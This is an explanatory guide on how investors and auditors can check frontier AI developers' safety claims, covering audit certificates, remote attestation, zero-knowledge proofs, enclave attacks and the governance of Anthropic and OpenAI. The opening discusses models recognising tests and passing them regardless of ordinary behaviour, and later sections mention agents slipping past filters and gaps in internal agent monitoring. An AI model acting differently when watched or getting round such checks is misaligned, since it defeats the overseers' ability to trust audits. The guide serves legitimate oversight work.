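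Suppose a model passes 300 tests but recognised 270 of them as tests, and would have passed those regardless of how it behaves elsewhere. Only the other 30 are evidence about its ordinary behaviour, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1% to 9.5%. In practice, the auditor doesn't know which tests the model recognised, so they can't calculate the true bound.

A failed test is still good evidence of a problem, because the model misbehaved even though it may have known it was being tested. Auditors can make a test harder to recognize by building it from real tasks, and can compare the results with logs of ordinary use. A model's ability to recognize tests barely affects controls that work without its cooperation, such as a rule that two employees must approve access to the weights.

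### What each certificate covers

Most customers and investors never see the records of an audit. They see a badge on a website, and the most common badges relate to five kinds of assessment:

| Assessment | Who sets the criteria | What the assessor examines | Period | Usually out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) | Design of controls over a described system | One day | Whether the controls kept working |
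| SOC 2 Type II | AICPA | Design and operation of those controls | Usually 3 to 12 months | Systems missing from the description; dangerous uses of the model |
| ISO 27001 | ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies | How the company manages information security | Three-year certificate with yearly checks | How well any one defence would resist an attack |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | How the company manages AI, including policies, roles and risk assessments | Three-year certificate with yearly checks | Whether a model is dangerous or a filter works |
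| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Controls and technical tests for a named AI agent | Yearly audit with tests every quarter | The company's other agents and internal systems |

#### SOC 2

Strictly speaking, SOC 2 is a report with an accountant's opinion, not a certificate. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists its five subjects as security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security. The company chooses which of the others to add and writes the description of the system that the accountant examines.

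A SOC 2 Type I report covers the design of controls, and a Type II report also covers their operating effectiveness. In a Type II report, the accountant lists each test and any exceptions, and this list is usually the most informative part. The accountant can give a qualified opinion, which means some controls fell short. A company with a qualified opinion can still truthfully tell customers that it has completed a SOC 2 examination, so a reader needs the report itself.

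OpenAI's *Trust Portal* offers a Type II report for 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, but only to users who log in. The report covers every subject except processing integrity (whether a system does its work completely and accurately). The previous report's period ended on 30 June 2025, so there is no gap between the two. However, an investor reading the latest report in December 2026 has no independent evidence about the past five months. Companies often fill such a gap with a "bridge letter", in which management says, without supporting evidence, that nothing important has changed.

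Certificates also cover only some products. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight business products, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex and the platform developers use to access its models. It has separate entries for government products. It does not list the consumer version of ChatGPT or the systems that OpenAI uses only internally.

SOC 2 may soon cover more AI-related subjects. A draft that the AICPA published in October 2026 lists model monitoring, data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and prompt manipulation as "points of focus", which guide an accountant's judgement but don't set a pass mark. According to Umesh, the new criteria would apply to examinations starting on or after 31 December 2027, though companies could adopt them early. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports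 a separate proposal to change the rules on how a company describes the system under examination.

#### ISO 27001

For ISO 27001, a certifier checks whether a company identifies its security risks, chooses controls to deal with them, and reviews and corrects its own work. The company decides which parts of its business the certification covers. It also writes a statement of applicability, which lists the standard's controls and explains why the company left any out. An investor should read this statement with the certificate.

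OpenAI's pages differ on which products the certificate covers. The *Security & privacy* page lists the developer platform, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. The compliance list from July 2026 adds several more, such as Codex and ChatGPT for Healthcare. One page may be out of date, but only the certificate would show which products the certifier included.

The same security page has a badge for STAR Level 1, a scheme run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The text beside it says the registry has "evaluated" OpenAI's services, but the badge is marked "Self-Assessment". A reader who skims the badges could easily mistake it for another independent audit.

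#### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that Schellman, an accredited certifier, had certified the company, and described this as independent validation of its framework for identifying, assessing and reducing AI risks (Anthropic, 2025). OpenAI's certificate covers more than its SOC 2 report does, including the models and both consumer and business products.

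The standard requires a company to have a process for handling risks, but it sets no minimum for how many attacks a filter must withstand and no limit on how dangerous a model may be. A company could therefore run an orderly process, accept a large risk, and keep its certificate.

Anthropic, for instance, had held its certificate for about four months when the gap opened in its weapons filters on contractor platforms. The gap lasted almost a year, and anyone who took the certificate as proof that the filters were running everywhere during that time was mistaken. The certifier may still have done its work well, because the standard doesn't require it to compare a filter's log with all the traffic to a model.

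#### AIUC-1

AIUC-1, launched in 2025, comes closest to testing what an AI system does. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that it has more than 50 controls in six areas, including safety, security and effects on society. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while an outside firm collects evidence about the applicant's procedures. Schellman became the first such firm in February 2026. The standards company BSI also offers this audit, which its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes as covering governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

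The company that wants the certificate decides what counts as an agent and which one to submit. KPMG (2026) announced that it had become the first of the four largest accounting firms to earn AIUC-1, with a certificate that covered one platform, aIQ Capture. The platform underwent more than 900 technical tests, including attempts to manipulate the agent through its inputs. The value of so many tests depends on how much they differed from one another, and a customer using another KPMG agent would learn very little from them.

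Some of the standard's controls cover the same dangers as frontier developers' misuse filters. *AIUC-1 Societal Safety Controls*, a guide from the software vendor Aguardic, lists cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction among them. But Zeltser warns that a company can satisfy some controls in the safety and society areas with documents alone. A reader therefore needs to ask which controls AIUC tested and which an auditor checked on paper.

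In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC began offering the certificate together with a SOC 2 examination. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The pairing makes sense because accountants check whether ordinary controls worked over a period, and AIUC repeats its test attacks every quarter. However, the review is comprehensive only for the chosen system. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells such work, warns in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a broader endorsement.

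### The safeguards that certificates miss

Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type I and II, ISO 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 for its commercial products. OpenAI has a similar set, and neither company lists AIUC-1. These assessments were designed mainly to reassure business customers that their data is safe and the service will keep running. They cover the four kinds of safeguard very unevenly.

An accountant who tests access to a company's live systems may also test access to the model weights stored there. Anthropic tells government buyers in its *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude* that Claude for Enterprise runs in a production environment covered by its SOC 2 Type II assessment. That gives no assurance about copies of the weights on research machines. Many SOC 2 reports also leave out controls run by a cloud provider and refer the reader to the provider's own report. An investor should ask whether the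 system description mentions model weights and where the company keeps the other copies.

A SOC 2 examination tests misuse filters very little. The accountant might usefully check that only authorised staff can change a filter's settings, but the usual criteria don't call for skilled people to spend weeks attacking it. For evidence of such testing, an investor needs a red-team report that states the version tested, the hours spent, the attackers' skills and how success was defined.

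Compliance certificates cover almost none of the monitoring of internal AI agents, because that monitoring isn't a product that customers buy. OpenAI's compliance list includes Codex as a service for customers, but that listing is not evidence about the agents that OpenAI's own researchers run. The outside testers who found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring during 2026 had to examine that system directly.

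An ISO/IEC 42001 audit can partly cover a company's rules for releasing models, since the certifier can ask who approves a new model and whether the company keeps records of its decisions. But a certificate on a website doesn't show that anyone has checked whether the rules worked for a particular launch.

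## Technical proof that a safeguard is in place

An auditor's report covers only the software the auditor saw, so everyone else has to trust that the developer runs the same software for its customers. Special hardware and cryptography can reduce the need for that trust by letting an outsider check which program ran.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), an earlier paper led by Miles Brundage, urged industry and universities to develop security features for AI chips, partly so that developers could back up their claims. These features now work on large models. So far, companies have mostly used them to show customers that their data stays private, which is a different claim from saying that they block misuse or protect model weights.

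### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program a distant computer is running. It needs a trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave, which is a protected area of a processor that keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory. The computer's owner can start and stop the program but shouldn't be able to read or change it.

1. The developer publishes the program's source code. Reviewers inspect it, build the program from it and calculate the program's hash, a short fingerprint. One common method, SHA-384, turns a file of any size into 384 bits, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different result.
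2. When the developer starts the program, the processor calculates the hash of what it loaded. This hash is the measurement.
3. The processor signs the measurement with a secret key. A certificate from the chip maker confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. The outsider checks the certificate and the signature, then compares the measurement with the reviewers' hash. If the two match, the processor loaded the program that the reviewers inspected.

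The outsider usually also sends a random number for the processor to include in the signed statement. Without this number, the developer could reuse an old statement from when it was still running the right program.

### A worked example with a misuse filter

Suppose a developer claims that every request to its chat product passed through a particular misuse filter. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves, for individual responses, that the filter was applied.

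The developer puts the filter inside a small "wrapper" program that handles all of the AI agent's input and output. The processor measures the wrapper as it starts. The developer then loads its agent, which stays private because the measurement doesn't cover it. When a user sends a request, the wrapper applies the filter, gets a response from the agent and calculates a hash of the request and response together. The processor signs a statement containing this hash and the measurement. The user can check the statement in about five milliseconds.

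Jin and colleagues tested their system by altering a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed statement in 100, and the response in another 100. The checks caught every alteration. The protected version took about 34% longer on average to run the filters and generate responses. Its server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, mainly because the whole program had to fit in memory. The cost ratio would probably be much lower for a large developer, whose main expense is running the model.

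To prove the claim for *every* request, the developer would need something more. The wrapper could number each exchange and record it in a log, and an auditor could look for missing numbers and compare the total with the company's billing records. Even then, the proof would rest on seven assumptions:

1. Whoever runs the attestation system measures programs correctly and keeps the signing keys secret. For Jin and colleagues this was Amazon, whose cloud service they used.
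2. Nobody has physically tampered with the machine.
3. A competent reviewer has inspected the wrapper's code and confirmed that it produces the published hash.
4. The agent can't get around the wrapper. If it can run commands inside the enclave, it might be able to switch the filter off.
5. Any outside services work as promised. Jin and colleagues ran one filter, Llama Guard 3, through another company's service, so the attestation covered the call to that service but not the model that answered it.
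6. Users have no other route to the model. An attested filter on Anthropic's public app, for example, would have revealed nothing about the contractor platforms where its filters were off.
7. The filter recognises harmful requests. In Jin and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe cases, and 41% of the cases it flagged as unsafe were safe.

Jin and colleagues also require the filter to be open source, which would help criminals look for ways past it. A frontier developer might prefer to show the code only to an auditor, who would then publish its hash. Investors would have to trust the auditor's inspection, but they could check for themselves that the developer was using the inspected version.

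### Committing to a model or a log

A developer can also use a hash commitment, which lets others check later that a file hasn't changed. Before an outside test, for example, the developer could publish the hash of its model weights. If it later gave the auditor access to the weights, the auditor could recalculate the hash and confirm that the developer hadn't switched models partway through. This works because, with a secure hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash.

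If the file is short and easy to guess, such as a yes-or-no release decision, an outsider could hash both possible answers and see which one matches. The developer prevents this by adding a long random number before hashing, and reveals that number only when it reveals the decision.

Logs are often too long or too sensitive to reveal in full. A developer can instead build a Merkle tree by hashing each entry, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. The developer publishes only that final hash. To prove that one entry belongs to a log of a million, it reveals the entry and about 20 hashes from the tree, which take up 640 bytes if each is 32 bytes long.

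*AEX* (2026) proposes something similar for AI services. A provider would sign a record linking each request to its output and chain the records with hashes. The format of ordinary requests and responses would stay the same.

Commitments stop a company from rewriting its records, but they don't stop it from recording something false. A developer that publishes a hash of its monitoring log once a year has up to a year to remove an embarrassing entry. If it publishes hourly, it has at most an hour, though it could still leave an AI agent out of the log.

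### Running a secret test on a secret model

Developers don't want to hand over their weights, and auditors don't want developers to see their test questions and train on them. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use an enclave to keep both secret. The developer sends in an encrypted model, and the auditor sends in encrypted questions and scoring software. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall score, with a signed statement linking it to the hashes of the model and the test. Users can later ask for proof that a response came from the model that got that score.

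The researchers tested a prototype on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, with 500 prompts for each of three standard tests. The enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs large models, so they had to compress the model. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. It produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, while the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU produced 202 tokens per second at a cost of $0.12 per 100,000.

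Most of the overhead came from the lack of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect it to fall to as little as five times with a GPU that supports attestation, and it may fall further. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 in which protection reduced output by 2.9% when the chip handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one.

This method suits tests with fixed questions and automatic scoring. It is less useful for red-teaming because testers need to read each answer before deciding what to try next.

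### Zero-knowledge proofs

Developers can use cryptography to prove a similar result without special hardware. In a zero-knowledge proof, a developer convinces an outsider that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The developer first commits to its weights. The auditor then sends a question and receives the model's answer, along with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model.

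#### How a proof can be quicker to check than the calculation

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that the product of two matrices, *A* and *B*, is *C*. If each has 10,000 rows and columns, recalculating the product the standard way takes about 10^12 multiplications. Instead, the auditor can pick a random column of numbers *r* and check whether

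*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

This takes about 3 × 10^8 multiplications, some 3,300 times fewer. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the check will almost certainly detect the error. When the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime of about two billion, the chance of missing the error is at most one in two billion.

In this simple version, the auditor can still see the matrices. A zero-knowledge system runs more elaborate checks on committed values and uses random numbers to hide those values. The developer can also derive the random choices from a hash of its own commitments, so it can't tailor a false answer to them and doesn't need to wait for an auditor to choose *r*.

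#### Costs and model sizes

Proofs have become practical for much larger models in the past two years. The table uses figures from Song and from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*.

| System | Model | Reported proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2, 81.3 million parameters | 3,652 seconds on 128 virtual processors | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion | 803 seconds on one GPU | Yes |
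| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens on one GPU, in batches of 24 | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one GPU | No |
| FlashProve-Next (2026) | Qwen3-0.6B, about 0.6 billion | 450 seconds of GPU time per response | Designed to, but the security proof is incomplete |

The times aren't directly comparable, because the systems prove different things and Llama 4 Maverick uses only 16.15 billion of its parameters for each token. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework that can support the larger DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

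In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype of provable inference for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists internal security among the possible uses, along with checking whether companies comply with rules on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the software's overhead at 70 to 95 times. Song gives a similar range, measured against the time an ordinary server takes to process the same text.

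Each proof takes 9 seconds, which is too much computing time for every chat message but practical for an audit. Proofs for a test of 1,000 short questions would take about two and a half hours on one GPU. *NanoZK* (2026), which describes another proof system, likewise recommends using minutes-long proofs for audits and spot checks, not live conversation.

By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most likely continuation of the text. That could be enough for a multiple-choice test. Solberg's system covers a whole response, including the point where the model stopped writing. Its proofs cost about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, but they leak information about the model's weights. About 20,000 proofs would reveal weights that a developer had kept secret, so Solberg recommends the system for open models.

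#### Proving the model that customers use

FlashProve and Sable both use versions of a model that compute with whole numbers, because the ordinary arithmetic of AI chips can give slightly different results from one run to the next. FlashProve's version of Llama 4 chose a different next token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If a developer serves the usual version to customers, a proof about the whole-number version doesn't strictly apply to the model they use.

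Song tries to close this gap by checking the original calculations with a margin for rounding errors. To save time, the system proves only a random sample. If a share *σ* of the work is bad, *k* random checks all miss it with probability (1 − *σ*)^*k*. With *σ* = 0.5 and *k* = 105, this is about 2.5 × 10^−32, so even a developer that tries repeatedly has almost no chance of going undetected.

The weakness is the default threshold of 0.5, which would let a provider skip just under half of the work on every response and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would require about 6.6 times as much proving. Song considers the default adequate for common forms of cheating, such as secretly using a smaller model, which would make nearly all of the work bad. But a developer could let a dangerous answer through by skipping a single filter decision, a much smaller part of the work.

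A filter's decisions may be easier to prove than the main model's output because the filter is usually smaller. Suppose the filter needs 5% as much computing as the main model, and a proof takes 50 times as much computing as the original calculation. Proving every filter decision would then take 2.5 times as much computing as running the main model. Proving a random 1% of decisions would take 2.5% as much, but the developer would have to commit to all of the filter's decisions before learning which ones it had to prove.

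*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026), as Song describes it, shows that a provider can fill a large, publicly known model design with zeros or other trivial weights, so that the hidden model does far less work than its size suggests. The proof would still be valid because the provider did commit to those weights. An auditor therefore needs to test the committed model as well as check the proofs.

### Proofs about training data

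An auditor who searches a model's training data for dangerous virology papers also needs to know that the developer handed over all of the data.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents ways to check that a declared set of data produced a given model. In one, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the starting number that determines the "random" choices made in training. This makes it harder to try different seeds until one produces a convenient result. An auditor who has the seed, the data and copies of the model saved at different stages can repeat parts of the training and check whether the results match.

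A second method relies on models temporarily fitting recent training examples unusually well. If a developer claims to have used a document at a certain stage of training, a copy of the model saved soon afterwards should predict that document better than it would have without that recent training. The two methods caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including every known attack on an earlier type of training proof.

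A small addition to the training data is probably harder to catch than a large one, because repeated training runs rarely match exactly and the ordinary differences between them could hide the effect of a few extra documents. To look for a particular document, the auditor also needs a copy of it. And unless a zero-knowledge version is available, the auditor needs to see the developer's data and saved models, which are among its most closely guarded secrets.

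*zkLLMPoT* (2026) works towards such a version. The auditor sees the model's design, a set of test passages, a commitment to the weights and a claimed result, but not the weights themselves. The proof can also compare the model with an earlier copy. This is useful evidence about what training achieved, but the public part of the proof doesn't identify the training documents, so it wouldn't show that the virology papers were missing.

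### What companies have deployed

The best-known system of this kind is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which Apple has used since 2024 to process AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. A phone sends its data only to servers that can prove they are running software listed in a public log. Apple has let outside researchers inspect the software, published some of the source code and offered rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws. However, users still have to trust the company that designs the server chips, which is Apple itself.

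AI developers are starting to offer similar services. Cohere, a Canadian developer, added confidential computing to its Model Vault product in September 2026. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the company plans to publish the software that runs the service so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't store or leak data. Until it does, auditors can't compare the running program with source code they have inspected.

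OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers on 25 November. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) explains that customers' prompts stay encrypted until they reach isolated, attested hardware that OpenAI's staff can't look inside.

This privacy could weaken another safeguard, because staff can't review customers' prompts for misuse if the company can't read them. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), describes OpenAI's solution, an automated safety review that doesn't show the content to employees. In September, Anthropic announced a different approach, in which customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts and Anthropic's automated monitoring sends any warnings directly to them. Investors should ask whether the attested software includes the safety review, and what happens after the review finds possible misuse.

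#### Who has inspected these systems

Smaller providers have used attested hardware for longer, and their record is mixed. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reviewed several services that rely on it. Much of the services' software builds on dstack, a package that the security firm zkSecurity audited in 2025. Miller found no other professional audits, and volunteers have done most of the checking.

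Two providers had serious incidents in November 2026. At Phala, attackers breached a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the hardware worked, but the attested software had a flaw. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker got through NEAR's gateway to a control that had no password and could run new code.

Volunteers had come close to preventing the NEAR AI attack. The app company teemoon had reviewed every version of the software since July, and in August it flagged the missing password. But it missed the flaw in the gateway and didn't realise that the control could run code. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, also missed a weakness in the encryption used by Venice, another provider. Publishing code allows outsiders to find its flaws, but they may take months.

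### When the developer can reach the machine

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access could defeat the protection on leading server processors. In one attack, TEE.fail, they placed a small device between a memory chip and its slot to observe the encrypted data passing through. CyberInsider reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker also needs control of the operating system, and the attack takes about three minutes.

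The attack works because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so an observer can recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them. The researchers extracted signing keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines. They also said, as quoted by The Hacker News (2025), that the stolen keys let an attacker run AI work outside the protection of Nvidia's GPUs. A developer with such a key could pass an attestation check while running a different program.

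*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a fix requires changes to the processor itself. It also points out that machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack, because someone has to install the device in person.

That is much more reassuring for a customer who fears an outside thief than for an investor who wants proof about the developer, because a developer with its own data centre controls the guards, the machines and the operating system. The proof is stronger if the machines belong to an independent cloud company, because that company would have to take part in any fraud. Auditors could also seal the machines or open a few at random.

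### Reliance on chip makers

Attestation replaces trust in the developer with trust in the chip maker. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's system, users have to trust that AMD built no backdoor into the chip, keeps its main keys safe and issues genuine certificates, and that the software controlling the protection has no exploitable flaws.

This last assumption has already failed for one older generation of AMD server chips. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that extracted a root secret from which the chip derives its signing keys. The attack used only software, so physical security at the data centre wouldn't stop it.

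Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers. Faking a result would then require compromising all of the hardware, or at least the hardware the reader trusts. But each extra system also holds a copy of the secret model and test questions, so a weakness in any of them could expose both. Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a chip maker, but they require much more computation.

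Attestation also isn't available on every chip. Song notes that the usual methods don't work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, both of which Anthropic uses. A developer could therefore have excellent proof that covers only part of its service.

### Copies outside the proof

A proof covers only the machines and responses for which the developer provides one. The developer might also run the same model without a filter on a research server, and the attested service would look no different. Customers can protect themselves by rejecting any response without a valid proof, but this doesn't reveal what the developer does internally.

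One way to control copies of a model's weights is to encrypt them and release the key only to approved machines. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one such proposal, the Weight Custody Manifest from the company OPAQUE. Its public demonstration used made-up attestation data instead of data from real chips, so it doesn't yet show that the system works in practice. Even a working version wouldn't control any unencrypted copies the developer had made earlier.

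Computing records can reveal a secret training run, but they are less useful for showing that no unprotected copy of a model exists, because a single copy might need only a few machines. For now, that claim depends on access records, interviews and inspections.

### The right program can still be unsafe

These methods can prove that a developer ran a certain program, but not that the program is safe. For example, NEAR AI's hardware correctly identified the program being run, but an attacker could take over that program. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their own system as proof of safety, partly because a dishonest developer could run a well-known filter and deliberately design its agent to get past it.

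Technical proof is best combined with testing. A red-team report can include the hash of the exact filter the testers attacked. If the developer then attests to that hash with every response, customers know they are getting the same filter. When the developer changes the filter, the hash changes too, so anyone relying on the report can see straight away that the old test no longer applies.

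## Company structures meant to make safety promises binding

A developer can use attestation to prove which filter it is running today and still switch that filter off next month because customers dislike the refusals. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given bodies outside management some power over such decisions. The value of these structural guarantees depends on rules found mostly in legal documents, and on whether anyone would use them.

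### Five questions to ask of any structure

Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that fails its safety tests. An investor can judge the structure behind that promise with five questions:

1. Who can enforce it? Somebody needs a legal right to act, such as a veto over releases, a vote to replace directors or standing to sue.
2. What information do they receive? A committee that hears about a failed test after the launch can't prevent the launch.
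3. Who can remove them? A director whom the chief executive can dismiss will find it hard to overrule the chief executive.
4. Who can change the rules? A veto is worth little if shareholders can abolish it as soon as someone uses it.
5. Has anyone ever used the power? If not, nobody knows how managers, staff and investors would react.

One bad answer can cancel out four good ones, so there is no point in averaging them into a score.

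### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines the purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The filing also sets out five classes of shares, which separate votes from money:

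| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
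| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees, none of whom may have a financial stake in Anthropic. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the general vote, which the founders control, elects the other three. But according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026), filling one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. A reviewer should find out who gives that approval, because without that seat the trust elects only three of the seven directors.

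#### What the trustees can do

Anthropic's trustees can't stop a launch themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to replace directors, and the new directors could then overrule or replace the chief executive. That might work against a slow decline in standards, but it would probably take too long to stop a launch planned within days.

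It is also unclear whether a risky launch has to go to the board. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (*As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026) that he didn't think he had seen an explicit requirement for this in the prospectus.

The trustees' information comes partly from the charter. Before the offering, Anthropic had to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. The trust can also learn a lot from the directors it elects. Two of them, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. An investor should ask whether that committee sees test results before each launch and passes them on to the trustees.

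The trustees may not have the expertise to understand the results. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, described the trustees as experts in AI and ethics. The current four are a global health leader, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

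#### Who chooses the trustees

Trustees elect one another by majority vote for one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Shareholders do not vote on trustees, but the board's nominating committee gets advance notice of appointments. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. Most listed companies would need independent directors on such a committee, but Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies", and the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic one.

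Empty seats are a less obvious weakness. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, an earlier analysis, criticized the trust for not replacing two departed trustees or filling a vacancy on the board. In early October 2026, one of the trust's four board seats was empty again, according to loops. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders, and the charter let the chief executive break a tie, so the trust had no majority while the seat was empty. A reviewer should check whether the seat has been filled and whether the new charter keeps the tie-break.

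#### Who can overrule the trust

The founders vote their special share as a group, and any four of the seven can decide how to vote it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't agree, the share follows the split among Class A votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would then become the most powerful voter.

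Until then, the founders can win any general vote with their 50.1%, but under Delaware law the board has to approve a charter change before shareholders vote on it. Since the trust elects most of the board, the founders can't rewrite the charter against the trust's wishes.

According to an early critique, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust on terms Anthropic had not published. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can now do so if the employees vote with them.

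This partly addresses early critics' worry about outside investors. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, but their shares carry no general vote. The people who can overrule the trust are now insiders. Many of them believe in the company's mission, but many also own its shares, and the employees work for the founders. Before relying on the trust, a reviewer should check what majority is required from each group and whether the trustees would hear about the vote in time to respond. Loops noted in October that the trust agreement itself was still private.

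Suppliers may also have influence without votes. Zinner notes that their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent, though this doesn't show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

The trust has used its power to appoint directors, but it is not publicly known to have removed one or stopped a release. Amodei, not the trust, announced the pause on new models in November 2026.

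### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove all of its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, could have challenged the restructuring but agreed not to object after OpenAI made several commitments to them.

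Most importantly, the OpenAI foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds, Stokel-Walker reports. This power is much more direct than that of Anthropic's trustees.

OpenAI also agreed that the company's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security matters. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, must stay off the company's board but may attend its meetings and receive the information its directors get. Delaware required the foundation to have at least two directors who are not on the company's board within a year. Kolter is one, and the foundation appointed a second in September 2026, about a month before the deadline.

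Most of the foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board, so they are largely supervising themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The committee also comes in late. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether it is safe to release. If the committee gets the test results only after that decision, objecting will mean stopping a launch that staff and customers already expect.

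Investors can't enforce the undertakings, because OpenAI gave them to the attorneys general. Those officials can go to court, but they have many other duties and few staff who understand frontier models. OpenAI has to notify Delaware's attorney general before it makes significant changes to its governance, so it would be hard to weaken the committee in secret. Anyone considering investing when OpenAI eventually goes public has reason to check whether the undertakings will still apply afterwards.

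### When OpenAI's structure was tested

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that then controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal power to do this, and no investor could vote the directors out. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

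An independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if a board blocked a dangerous model. But employees and a major investor were able to reverse the board's decision even though they had no vote on the board. Anthropic's trustees could face the same pressure, since they would also be left with very little if the staff quit.

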